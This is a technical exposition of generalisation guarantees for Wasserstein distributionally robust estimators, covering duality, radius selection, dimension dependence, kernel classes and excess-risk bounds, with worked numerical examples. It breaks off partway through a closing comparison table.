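# Out-of-sample guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust estimators, and how large the radius must be

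## Worst-case estimators, Wasserstein balls and the usual theory of generalisation

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing a decision, or fitting a predictive model, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. It starts from a set of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data, finds each candidate's highest expected loss over that set, and picks the candidate for which this loss is lowest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Many newer versions use a ball, meaning every distribution within a certain radius of the training sample. The radius is often measured in Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability mass must move, at minimum,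 to turn one distribution into the other.

Worst-case estimators are attractive for learning theory because, if the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is at least the true expected loss for every model at once. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) argue that this spares the statistician the machinery of VC theory, the classical way of accounting for the size of a family of models, and that the resulting bounds may even cover families of infinite VC dimension. How useful these bounds are depends on the radius. A ball that is too small can miss the true distribution, and one that is too large gives a valid bound that is too loose to help.

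### Training loss after a choice

Suppose the data are N independent draws $z_1,\dots,z_N$ from an unknown distribution P, where each z is a point in d dimensions, features and label together. Write $\ell_h(z)$ for the loss of a hypothesis h at the point z. The true expected loss and the average training loss are

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell_h(z)],\qquad R_N(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_h(z_i).$$

The training loss is the expected loss under the empirical distribution $P_N$, which puts weight 1/N on each sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the hypothesis $\hat h$ with the smallest training loss from the hypothesis class H, the set of candidates.

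For a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. For $\hat h$ it is too low on average, and Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this in a line:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{h\in H} R_N(h)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}[R_N(h)]\;=\;\min_{h\in H}R(h).$$

The minimum on the left can fall on a different hypothesis for each sample, while the minimum on the right is over hypotheses that stay fixed across samples. So on average $\hat h$ looks at least as good as the best hypothesis in the class, even though its true loss is never below $\min_h R(h)$. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

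The gap can be large even when ERM chooses among only 100 classifiers. Suppose each labels points by independent coin flips, so its true error rate is 50 percent, and there are ten training points. The chance that a given classifier makes at most one mistake on them is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 66 percent. When that happens, ERM picks a classifier with a training error of 10 percent or less.

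Without the choice, there would be almost nothing to prove. Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, and for a fixed h with losses in that range it gives

$$\Pr\big(|R_N(h)-R(h)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solve, we find that the gap is below $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.043. It does not depend on the dimension of the data or the complexity of h.

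Hoeffding's inequality fails for $\hat h$ because $\hat h$ depends on the same data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives an example in which points fall uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, with label −1 below one half and +1 above. A classifier memorises the training labels and outputs +1 everywhere else. Its training error is zero, so it minimises the training error over the class of all functions, but its true error is one half for every N. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) identifies two sources of randomness, the sample over which one averages and the function that one averages. Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the first.

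It helps to see exactly where the trouble enters. Let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis in the class under the true distribution. The excess risk of $\hat h$, its true loss minus that of $h^*$, splits as

$$R(\hat h)-R(h^*)=\big[R(\hat h)-R_N(\hat h)\big]+\big[R_N(\hat h)-R_N(h^*)\big]+\big[R_N(h^*)-R(h^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat h$ minimises the training loss. The bracket containing only $h^*$ involves a fixed hypothesis, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound it. In the remaining bracket, $R(\hat h)-R_N(\hat h)$, the hypothesis could be any member of $H$. The standard approach is to bound the largest gap over the whole class, $\sup_{h\in H}|R(h)-R_N(h)|$. Twice this gap bounds the excess risk. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap tends to zero as $N$ grows.

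### Measuring the size of a class

For a finite class of m hypotheses, the probability that at least one gap is large is at most the sum of the m separate probabilities. This multiplies Hoeffding's bound by m, and the guaranteed gap becomes $\sqrt{\log(2m/\delta)/(2N)}$. With the same 1,000 samples, going from one hypothesis to a million raises the guaranteed gap only from 0.043 to about 0.094. The formula is vacuous for an infinite class, but there are several ways around this.

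The oldest approach uses the fact that N points admit at most $2^N$ labellings, so even an infinite class of classifiers behaves like a finite one on a sample. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier on a line assigns +1 to the right of t and −1 to the left. It can give a single point either label, but it can't give the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and on N distinct points the class produces only N + 1 of the $2^N$ labellings. In general, if the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows only polynomially in N, so its logarithm becomes small relative to N.

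Rademacher complexity measures instead how well the class can fit pure noise. Draw signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$ by fair coin flips and compute

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(F)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

With the thresholds and two points, the class matches three of the four sign patterns, scoring 1 on each, and scores at most 0 on the fourth, so the average is 3/4. This average falls like $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of points grows, whereas for a class that can match every pattern it stays at 1. For linear functions $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$ and $\|x\|\le r$, the supremum equals $B$ times the length of $\frac1N\sum\sigma_i x_i$, and the mean squared length of that vector is at most $r^2/N$. The complexity is therefore at most $Br/\sqrt N$ in any dimension.

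The standard bound, for losses between 0 and 1 and F the class of losses $\ell_h$, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H simultaneously,

$$R(h)\le R_N(h)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(F)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses concentration, symmetrisation and random signs. Changing one sample moves the largest gap by at most 1/N, so by McDiarmid's inequality the largest gap stays close to its mean. To bound the mean, the proof replaces the true expectation with the average over a second, imaginary sample. Swapping a real point with its imaginary partner leaves the distribution unchanged, so random signs can be inserted in front of the differences. Separating the two samples then gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) notes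 that the Rademacher approach covers real-valued losses and can adapt to the observed sample, while VC bounds are typically worst-case statements about 0–1 classification.

The covering number of a class at scale ε is the number of hypotheses needed so that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. Suppose k parameters between 0 and 1 determine each hypothesis h, and shifting each parameter by at most ε changes the loss at any point by at most ε. A grid of roughly $(1/2\varepsilon)^k$ hypotheses then covers the class. Applying the finite-class bound to the grid, adding 2ε for the rounding and setting ε to $1/\sqrt N$ gives a largest gap of order $\sqrt{k\log N/N}$. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) names sharper versions due to Pollard and Dudley. Covering numbers matter later because they can appear in the formula for a radius, where a reader looking for a VC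 dimension may overlook them.

The excess risk of ERM is roughly at most of order $\sqrt{VC/N}$ for a class of finite VC dimension, or $1/\sqrt N$ plus the Rademacher complexity when the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2017) quotes both forms. The rate can be faster than $1/\sqrt N$ if the variance of the loss difference between $h$ and $h^*$ is at most $c$ times the excess risk of $h$. For a fixed function, the excess risk $r$ then satisfies roughly $r\lesssim\sqrt{cr/N}$, which rearranges to $r\lesssim c/N$. van der Laan extends the argument to whole classes, where extra complexity terms usually make the rate slower than $1/N$.

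For binary classification with 0–1 loss, a better estimator cannot in general avoid the dependence on the class. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls the field's central result, links uniform convergence and learnability to finite VC dimension. When the VC dimension is infinite, no estimator, robust or otherwise, achieves small excess risk at a rate that holds for every distribution. So a theorem that does not involve VC dimension must restrict something else, such as the smoothness of the loss or the spread and dimension of the data.

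### The ball and the distance

The robust estimator replaces the training loss by a worst case over an ambiguity set, here a ball of radius rho around the empirical distribution:

$$\hat h_{\rm rob}\in\arg\min_{h\in H}\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_h(z)].$$

At ρ = 0 this is ordinary ERM. The distance $W_p$ comes from optimal transport. Picture Q and Q′ as two piles of earth of equal mass. A transport plan π is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) whose marginals are Q and Q′, so that it records how much mass goes from where to where. Then

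$$W_p(Q,Q')=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\|z-z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For example, let Q put mass 1/2 on each of the points 0 and 2, and let Q′ put 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 2. Turning Q into Q′ requires moving at least 1/4 of the mass from 0 to 2, and moving exactly that much is enough. The $W_1$ distance is therefore 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. For $W_2$, the average squared distance moved is 1/4 × 4 = 1, so the $W_2$ distance is √1 = 1. In general, $W_1\le W_2$, so a $W_2$ ball lies inside the $W_1$ ball with the same centre and radius.

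A ball can also be defined with other measures of the difference between distributions, such as the popular Kullback–Leibler divergence. But as Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2019 tutorial, a Kullback–Leibler ball around $P_N$ contains only distributions that put all their mass on the training points. If the true distribution is continuous, no such ball of finite radius contains it. By contrast, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that put some mass at any given point of the sample space.

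For $W_1$ there is a second description, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem:

$$W_1(Q,Q')=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le1}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[f].$$

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest ratio of a change in f to the distance between its inputs. In the example above, f(z) = −z gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which matches the transport cost. So $|R(h)-R_N(h)|\le L\cdot W_1(P,P_N)$ for every hypothesis h whose loss has Lipschitz constant at most L.

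$W_1(P,P_N)$ is the largest gap between true and empirical averages over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Requiring the ball to contain P therefore means requiring uniform convergence over that whole class, which, after rescaling, contains the losses of any family of Lipschitz predictors. The hypothesis class drops out of the bound because this larger class replaces it, and as a result the radius depends on d.

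### The dual formula

As written, the worst case is a search over infinitely many distributions. Duality reduces it to a search over one number. For a $W_1$ ball, with ρ > 0,

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

Each training point may move to wherever the loss, minus a penalty of λ per unit of distance moved, is highest. One direction of the equality is easy to prove. For any Q in the ball, some plan moves $P_N$ to Q at average distance at most ρ. The expected loss under Q is the average under this plan of the loss minus λ times the distance, plus λ times the average distance. The first term is at most the average of the penalised suprema and the second is at most λρ, so the right-hand side is an upper bound for every λ.

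The harder half is proving that the best λ closes the gap completely. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short argument. The worst-case loss increases with the radius, and it is concave in the radius because mixing two distributions mixes their losses in the same proportions, while the transport cost of the mixture is at most the same mixture of their costs. A concave function is the lower envelope of its tangent lines, and the best λ is the slope of the tangent at ρ, the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius. The proof otherwise needs only a measurability condition, whereas earlier proofs often required conditions such as a piecewise concave loss. For $W_p$, the distance in the penalty becomes its p-th power and λρ becomes $\lambda\rho^p$. Stating the radius in these cost units can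 make a result look more favourable than it is, since a cost radius of 1/N under $W_2$ is a distance of $1/\sqrt N$.

The choice of p can determine whether the worst-case loss is finite. Suppose the data are real numbers with average square m and the loss is $z^2$. Under $W_1$ the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive radius, because a quadratic grows faster than any linear penalty. Under $W_2$ the inner supremum is finite once λ exceeds 1, and minimising over λ gives exactly $(\sqrt m+\rho)^2$. With m = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the training loss is 1 and the worst-case loss is 1.21.

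Now suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L, and take λ = L in the dual. Moving a point by some distance raises the loss by at most L times that distance, and the penalty cancels the gain, so each inner supremum is just $\ell(z_i)$. Hence

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(z_i)+\rho L.$$

The same bound holds for $W_p$ with p > 1, because its balls are smaller. For a convex Lipschitz loss on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ and a $W_1$ ball, the bound is an equality. To show this, we can move a fraction γ of the mass on a single training point a distance ρN/γ in the steepest direction. The transport cost is exactly ρ, and the gain in expected loss tends to ρL as γ shrinks to zero. In this limit, almost all the data stay in place while a vanishing amount of mass moves arbitrarily far. For linear predictors, the equality turns the robust problem into ordinary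 regularised regression or classification.

Without a Lipschitz loss, the worst case can be degenerate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at the origin. The training loss is 0, but the worst-case loss is 1 for every positive radius, because moving all the mass an arbitrarily small distance raises the loss to 1. The jump in the 0–1 loss can cause the same problem, which is why most of the theory works with smoother losses. Even with a Lipschitz loss, the size of the hypothesis class can still affect the guarantee through the Lipschitz constant L if the class contains ever steeper hypotheses.

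### Two kinds of guarantee

Theorems about robust estimators establish one of two things, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. An upper-bound guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(\hat h_{\rm rob})\ \le\ \sup_{W_p(Q,P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_{\hat h_{\rm rob}}(z)].$$

The statistician can in principle compute the right-hand side from the data, so the bound is a certificate for the model she is about to use. In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) call such a bound exact when it holds with no error term added on the right. An excess-risk guarantee instead bounds $R(\hat h_{\rm rob})-R(h^*)$, which compares the estimator with the best hypothesis in the class.

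Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the best hypothesis has a true loss of 0.10, the robust estimator has a true loss of 0.30, and its worst-case loss is 0.35. The certificate is valid and fairly tight, but the estimator's true loss is three times that of the best hypothesis. In the extreme case where the sample space is bounded and the radius is larger than its diameter, the ball contains every distribution on the space. The upper bound then holds with certainty, but the worst-case loss is the maximum loss over the space, and the estimator ignores the data. Conversely, an excess risk of at most 0.02 gives no numerical bound on the loss itself, because the loss of $h^*$ is unknown.

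Under ERM the distinction hardly matters, since a bound on the largest gap in the class yields both guarantees. Adding it to the training loss gives a certificate, and doubling it bounds the excess risk. For robust estimators, the two guarantees place different demands on the radius. A larger radius can only help the certificate hold. But Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, caution that this upper bound validates only the estimated objective value, and they regard the excess risk as more intricate because it involves the unknown $h^*$. Bounding the excess risk by their route also requires the worst-case loss of $h^*$ to be close to its true loss, which calls for a small radius.

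## Making the ball contain the true distribution

The classical way to set the radius is to make the ball so large that it contains the true distribution P with probability at least 1 − δ. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, did this for $W_1$ balls, and their proof of the upper-bound guarantee is very short. Suppose P lies in the ball. It is then one of the distributions over which the worst case is taken, so

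$$R(h)\ \le\ \sup_{W_1(Q,P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_h(z)]\qquad\text{for every } h.$$

The assumption that the ball contains P involves only P and the sample, not the hypothesis class. So when it is true, the inequality holds for every hypothesis at once, including the one the robust estimator selects from the same data.

The statistician can therefore enlarge the class after looking at the data, stop the optimiser early or pick a hypothesis by eye, and the certificate still holds for her choice. The smallest expected loss over the ball also gives her a lower bound on R(h). For linear regression with absolute error, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute the two bounds as the training error plus or minus ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, with the lower bound cut off at zero.

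The argument holds for any ambiguity set that contains P with probability 1 − δ, not only for a Wasserstein ball. Zeng and Lam state it in this general form, and use the event that the set contains P as a step towards an excess-risk bound. They also warn that the certificate can be loose, since the proof uses no other property of the set. For a Wasserstein ball, the only statistical problem is therefore to find a radius at which the ball contains P with that probability.

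### From a confidence level to a radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that P has light tails, meaning that for some exponent a > 1,

$$A=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(\|z\|^a)\big]<\infty.$$

Any distribution on a bounded set satisfies this condition, and so does any Gaussian, with a between 1 and 2. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mistakenly list the exponential distribution too. Its density falls like $e^{-z}$, while $\exp(z^a)$ grows faster than $e^{z}$ for every a > 1, so the expectation is infinite.

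The radius then comes from a concentration inequality that Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved for the distance between a distribution and its empirical version. For light tails and d ≠ 2,

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P,P_N)\ge\rho\big)\ \le\ \begin{cases}c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2N\rho^{\max(d,2)}\big)&\text{if }\rho\le1,\\ c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2N\rho^{a}\big)&\text{if }\rho>1.\end{cases}$$

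The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on a, A and d. In two dimensions the inequality has an extra logarithm. If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ρ, then once N is at least $\log(c_1/\delta)/c_2$ we get

$$\rho_N(\delta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

For smaller samples, the exponent is 1/a. With this radius, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − δ, so the certificate is an exact upper bound with at least that probability.

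Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also prove that the method is consistent. They let δ shrink with N, for example as $\exp(-\sqrt N)$, so that the failure probabilities have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the certificate then fails for only finitely many sample sizes. If the loss grows at most linearly and has no upward jumps, the certificate also converges to the lowest true loss in the class. But $\delta = \exp(-\sqrt N)$ requires a radius of order $N^{-1/(2d)}$, which is about 0.66 before constants when d = 11 and N = 10,000.

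When P has only a finite moment of some order q > 2, Fournier and Guillin's bound on the failure probability gains a term of roughly $N(N\rho)^{-q}$. This term equals δ when the radius is about $N^{1/q-1}\delta^{-1/q}$, which shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$. The radius therefore shrinks at the same rate in N as it does for lighter tails, but it grows like a power of 1/δ instead of a logarithm. Their theorem also covers the exponential distribution, with the same rate in N.

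### Why the exponent is 1/d

To see where 1/d comes from, we can ask how far a typical new point lies from its nearest sample. Let P be uniform on the unit cube, and measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, so that the points within r of a sample form a cube of volume $(2r)^d$. The N cubes together cover at most $N(2r)^d$ of the volume. A new point is therefore farther than r from every sample with probability at least $1-N(2r)^d$. Integrating this over r from 0 to $\tfrac12N^{-1/d}$, where it reaches zero, gives

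$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance to nearest sample}]\ \ge\ \frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,N^{-1/d}.$$

Turning $P$ into $P_N$ means moving all of its mass to sample points, and each bit of mass must travel at least the distance to the nearest one. So $W_1(P,P_N)$ is at least the right-hand side for every possible sample.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit the $N^{-1/d}$ lower bound to Dudley, who noted it in the 1960s for every distribution with a density. Their own version bounds the distance to any distribution supported on $N$ points, so reweighting or moving the samples does not improve the rate. Fournier and Guillin reach the same rate by cutting the cube into about $N$ cells and observing that, with probability bounded away from zero, half the cells contain no sample.

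The matching upper bound comes from an explicit transport plan that works scale by scale. At level j, cut the cube into $2^{dj}$ cells of side $2^{-j}$. The sample puts slightly too much mass in some cells and too little in others, and the total mismatch is on average at most $\sqrt{2^{dj}/N}$. Correcting it means moving that mass a distance of about $2^{-j}$, at a cost of

$$2^{-j}\sqrt{2^{dj}/N}=\frac{2^{(d/2-1)j}}{\sqrt N}.$$

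In one dimension, each level contributes less as the cells get finer, so the coarse levels dominate and the total is of order $1/\sqrt N$. In two dimensions, every level contributes the same amount, and there are about $\log N$ levels, which produces the extra logarithm. In three or more dimensions, the finest level dominates. It is best to stop refining at about $N$ cells, where the last correction and the remaining movement inside cells each contribute about $N^{-1/d}$.

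Confidence costs much less than dimension. On a sample space of diameter 1, replacing one sample moves mass 1/N by a distance of at most 1, so it changes $W_1(P,P_N)$ by at most 1/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, as Weed and Bach show,

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P,P_N)\ge\mathbb{E}[W_1(P,P_N)]+t\big)\le e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

A valid radius is therefore the mean distance plus $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. With 10,000 samples, the second term is 0.012 for δ = 0.05 and rises only to 0.021 for δ = 0.0001. This term doesn't depend on the dimension, so the curse of dimensionality affects the radius only through the mean distance.

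### Eleven dimensions

Take ten features and a real-valued label, so d = 11. With N = 10,000, the factor $N^{-1/11}$ is about 0.43, whereas a square-root rate would give 0.01. Halving the radius takes $2^{11}=2{,}048$ times as much data, or about 20 million samples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues put the factor at $2^n$ for n features, which would be 1,024 here, but their own radius shrinks like $N^{-1/(n+1)}$ and so gives $2^{n+1}$. (Their figure would be right for classification, where a label with two values adds no dimension, if the formula took account of that.)

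The constants matter too. Fournier (2022) worked them out in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* because earlier proofs left them implicit or made them very large. His formula bounds the mean of $W_1(P,P_N)$ by about $1.81\,N^{-1/11}$ for any distribution on the unit cube with d = 11, with distance again measured by the largest coordinate difference. The table shows the result for 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05.

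| Quantity, for d = 11 and N = 10,000 | Value |
|---|---|
| Square-root rate, $1/\sqrt N$ | 0.01 |
| Least possible $W_1(P,P_N)$ for uniform P | 0.20 |
| $N^{-1/11}$ without constants | 0.43 |
| Average distance between two random points of the cube | 0.74 |
| Radius from Fournier's bound plus the confidence term | 0.80 |
| Diameter of the cube | 1 |

The guaranteed radius is larger than the average distance between two points drawn independently and uniformly from the cube, so for the uniform distribution, pairing new points with samples at random would on average give a smaller distance than the bound. Part of this is slack in the proof, since for uniform P the true Wasserstein distance could be as low as 0.20. That is still twenty times the square-root rate of 0.01, and a ball of radius 0.01 around 10,000 samples never contains the uniform distribution. By the nearest-sample argument,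 a radius of 0.1 requires at least 19 million samples, and Fournier's bound on the mean falls to 0.1 only at about 70 trillion.

Euclidean distance makes the explicit bound worse. On a ball of diameter 1, Fournier's constant for d = 11 rises to about 6.0, which gives a bound of 2.6 at N = 10,000. This exceeds the diameter, so it rules nothing out. The bound drops below the diameter only after about 370 million samples. Fournier estimates that his Euclidean constants are at worst about 15 times too large, and hopes that even this is pessimistic.

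The empirical distribution may converge to P faster for real data than for uniformly distributed data. Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of P. If the data lie on a smooth three-dimensional surface inside the eleven-dimensional space, the distance shrinks at nearly $N^{-1/3}$, which is about 0.05 at 10,000 samples. If P is supported on finitely many points, the rate is $1/\sqrt N$. Tightly clustered data can also show the fast rate at moderate N, slowing down only once the sample is large enough to resolve the inside of the clusters. However, the statistician must know the structure beforehand to use these faster rates in a certificate, because the radius formula takes the dimension as an input.

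Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend their own radius for practice. They give three reasons why it is too large:

- The constants that come out of the concentration proof are conservative.
- The formula ignores the observed data.
- The worst-case loss can exceed the true loss even when P lies outside the ball.

One suggestion is to calibrate the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. For the theory, the most important point is that containing $P$ is sufficient for the certificate but far from necessary. For a single fixed hypothesis whose loss is convex and $L$-Lipschitz on the whole space, the worst-case loss is $R_N(h)+\rho L$. If the loss is also bounded on the support of $P$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough for this worst-case loss to bound the true risk with high probability. For linear predictors, too, radii much smaller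 than those needed to contain $P$ are enough.

### Kernel classes of infinite VC dimension

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues extend the guarantee to kernel methods, and on this basis they state that it holds even when the VC dimension is infinite. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. It equals the inner product $\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$, where Φ maps inputs to vectors in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The hypotheses $h(x)=\langle h,\Phi(x)\rangle$ are linear in Φ(x) but can be highly nonlinear in x. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, they can produce any labels on any finite set of distinct inputs, so the VC dimension is infinite.

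Coverage of P bounds the true loss of these hypotheses as well, since the argument never used linearity. The difficulty is computational, because the worst-case loss of a nonlinear hypothesis over the original ball is hard to evaluate. So Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues move the problem into the feature space. They assume a concave growth function g with

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|\le g(\|x-x'\|).$$

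If a transport plan moves $P_N$ to P at average distance ρ, it moves the feature vectors by at most g(ρ) on average, because g is concave. A feature-space ball of radius g(ρ), or $\sqrt2\,g(\rho)$ for regression, therefore contains the image of P. The hypotheses are linear in feature space, and for a convex Lipschitz loss the robust problem becomes a convex program with one coefficient per training point.

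For the Gaussian kernel, $g(t)=\max(\sqrt{2\gamma},1)\,t$, so the radius still shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, where d is the dimension of the original data, not of the infinite-dimensional feature space. The norm of h still matters, because for the hinge loss $\max(0,1-y\,h(x))$ the worst-case loss over the feature-space ball is at least the radius times $\|h\|$.

Suppose γ = 1/2, so that g(t) = t, and suppose two training inputs at distance 0.1 have opposite labels. A hypothesis h with zero hinge loss on both must take values at least 2 apart on them, so $\|h\|\ge2/0.1=20$. At a radius of 0.43, its certificate is at least 0.43 × 20 = 8.6. The hypothesis that outputs zero everywhere has a hinge loss of 1 on every point and a certificate of 1. The guarantee therefore covers the hypotheses that give the class infinite VC dimension, but its bounds for them are worse than its bound for the zero hypothesis.

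### A larger class in place of the hypothesis class

By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, a $W_1$ ball around the empirical distribution contains P exactly when sample averages are within the ball's radius of expectations under P, uniformly over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Weed and Bach also state their rates as a result on approximating integrals by sample averages.

The nearest-sample argument gives a function whose true mean is far from its sample average. Let f(z) be the distance from z to its nearest sample. This f is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero on all the training points, but its true mean is at least 0.20 for the uniform distribution with d = 11 and N = 10,000. It is overfitted in the ordinary sense, and the radius must be large enough to allow for it whether or not H contains any function like it.

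Rademacher complexity gives the same rate. Suppose N points lie on a grid in the unit cube with spacing $s=N^{-1/d}$, and a coin flip assigns each point a value of +s/2 or −s/2. Any two values differ by at most s, and any two points are at least s apart, so some 1-Lipschitz function passes through all the values. Since this holds for every pattern of signs, the Rademacher complexity of the 1-Lipschitz class on the grid is at least $\tfrac12N^{-1/d}$, or about 0.22 in the running example. For linear functions with weights and inputs of norm at most 1, the complexity is at most 0.01. Requiring the ball to contain P means choosing a radius large enough for all 1-Lipschitz functions, even when the fitted model is linear.

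The hypothesis class itself comes back through the worst-case loss, which can be large for steep hypotheses. A family with a single parameter is enough to show this. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], let y be +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip independent of x, and give the hypothesis with parameter ω the loss

$$\ell_\omega(x,y)=\frac{1-y\sin(\omega x)}{2}.$$

The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the true loss is 1/2 for every ω because the labels are pure noise. Yet for almost every sample, we can find a very large ω that brings sin(ωx) as close as we like to the label at all N training points, so ERM can push the training loss towards zero. The classifiers sign(sin(ωx)) also have infinite VC dimension.

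Suppose a ball of radius 0.1 contains P, and x can move along the whole line. For ω = 1, the loss has Lipschitz constant 1/2 when distance is the sum of the distances in x and y, so the certificate exceeds the training loss by at most 0.05. For ω above π/0.1, about 31, every point on the line is within 0.1 of a point where sin(ωx) = −y. Moving each training point there raises its loss to 1, so the worst-case loss is 1 whatever the training loss was. This bound is valid, since the true loss is 1/2, but uninformative, since the loss can never exceed 1.

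In this example, every certificate is at least 1/2 because the ball contains P, and ω = 0 attains exactly 1/2 because its loss is constant. The robust estimator can therefore choose ω = 0 instead of a memorising hypothesis, and its certificate then equals the true loss, whereas the ERM estimate would be nearly zero.

This protection becomes a handicap when the true relationship between x and y is steep. Suppose y is the sign of sin(1000x), so that the hypothesis ω = 1000 has a true loss of about 0.18. Its certificate stays at 1 until the radius falls below π/1000, about 0.003. With one feature, where the radius shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, reaching that radius takes on the order of 100,000 samples. If the same rule acts on one of ten features and the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/11}$, it takes about $3\times10^{27}$ samples.

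## Excess-risk bounds that depend only on the best hypothesis

If the ambiguity set contains P, the worst-case loss of each hypothesis is an upper bound on its true loss. This alone doesn't show how close the robust estimator's true loss is to that of $h^*$, the best hypothesis in the class. Zeng and Lam showed that, under the same condition, the estimator's excess risk is at most the worst-case loss of $h^*$ minus the true loss of $h^*$, so the bound depends on no other hypothesis.

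### Splitting the excess risk

Let $\mathcal A$ be any ambiguity set, and write $\bar R(h)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal A}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_h(z)]$ for the worst-case loss of h. Adding and subtracting the worst-case losses of $\hat h_{\rm rob}$ and $h^*$ gives

$$R(\hat h_{\rm rob})-R(h^*)=\underbrace{\big[R(\hat h_{\rm rob})-\bar R(\hat h_{\rm rob})\big]}_{\le\,0\ \text{if}\ P\in\mathcal A}+\underbrace{\big[\bar R(\hat h_{\rm rob})-\bar R(h^*)\big]}_{\le\,0\ \text{by optimality}}+\underbrace{\big[\bar R(h^*)-R(h^*)\big]}_{\text{involves only}\ h^*}.$$

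The robust estimator minimises $\bar R$ over the class, so its worst-case loss cannot exceed that of $h^*$. And if P belongs to $\mathcal A$, the worst-case loss is at least the true loss for every hypothesis, including the one chosen from the data. Only the bracket with $h^*$ remains. Allowing for the chance that the set misses P, we get the general theorem. For every ε > 0,

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat h_{\rm rob})-R(h^*)>\varepsilon\big)\le\Pr(P\notin\mathcal A)+\Pr\big(\bar R(h^*)-R(h^*)>\varepsilon\ \big|\ P\in\mathcal A\big).$$

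The earlier split of ERM's excess risk is the same, with the training loss $R_N$ in place of $\bar R$.

| Part of the excess risk | ERM | Robust estimator |
|---|---|---|
| True loss of the chosen hypothesis minus its estimate | Needs a uniform bound over the class | At most 0 if the set contains P |
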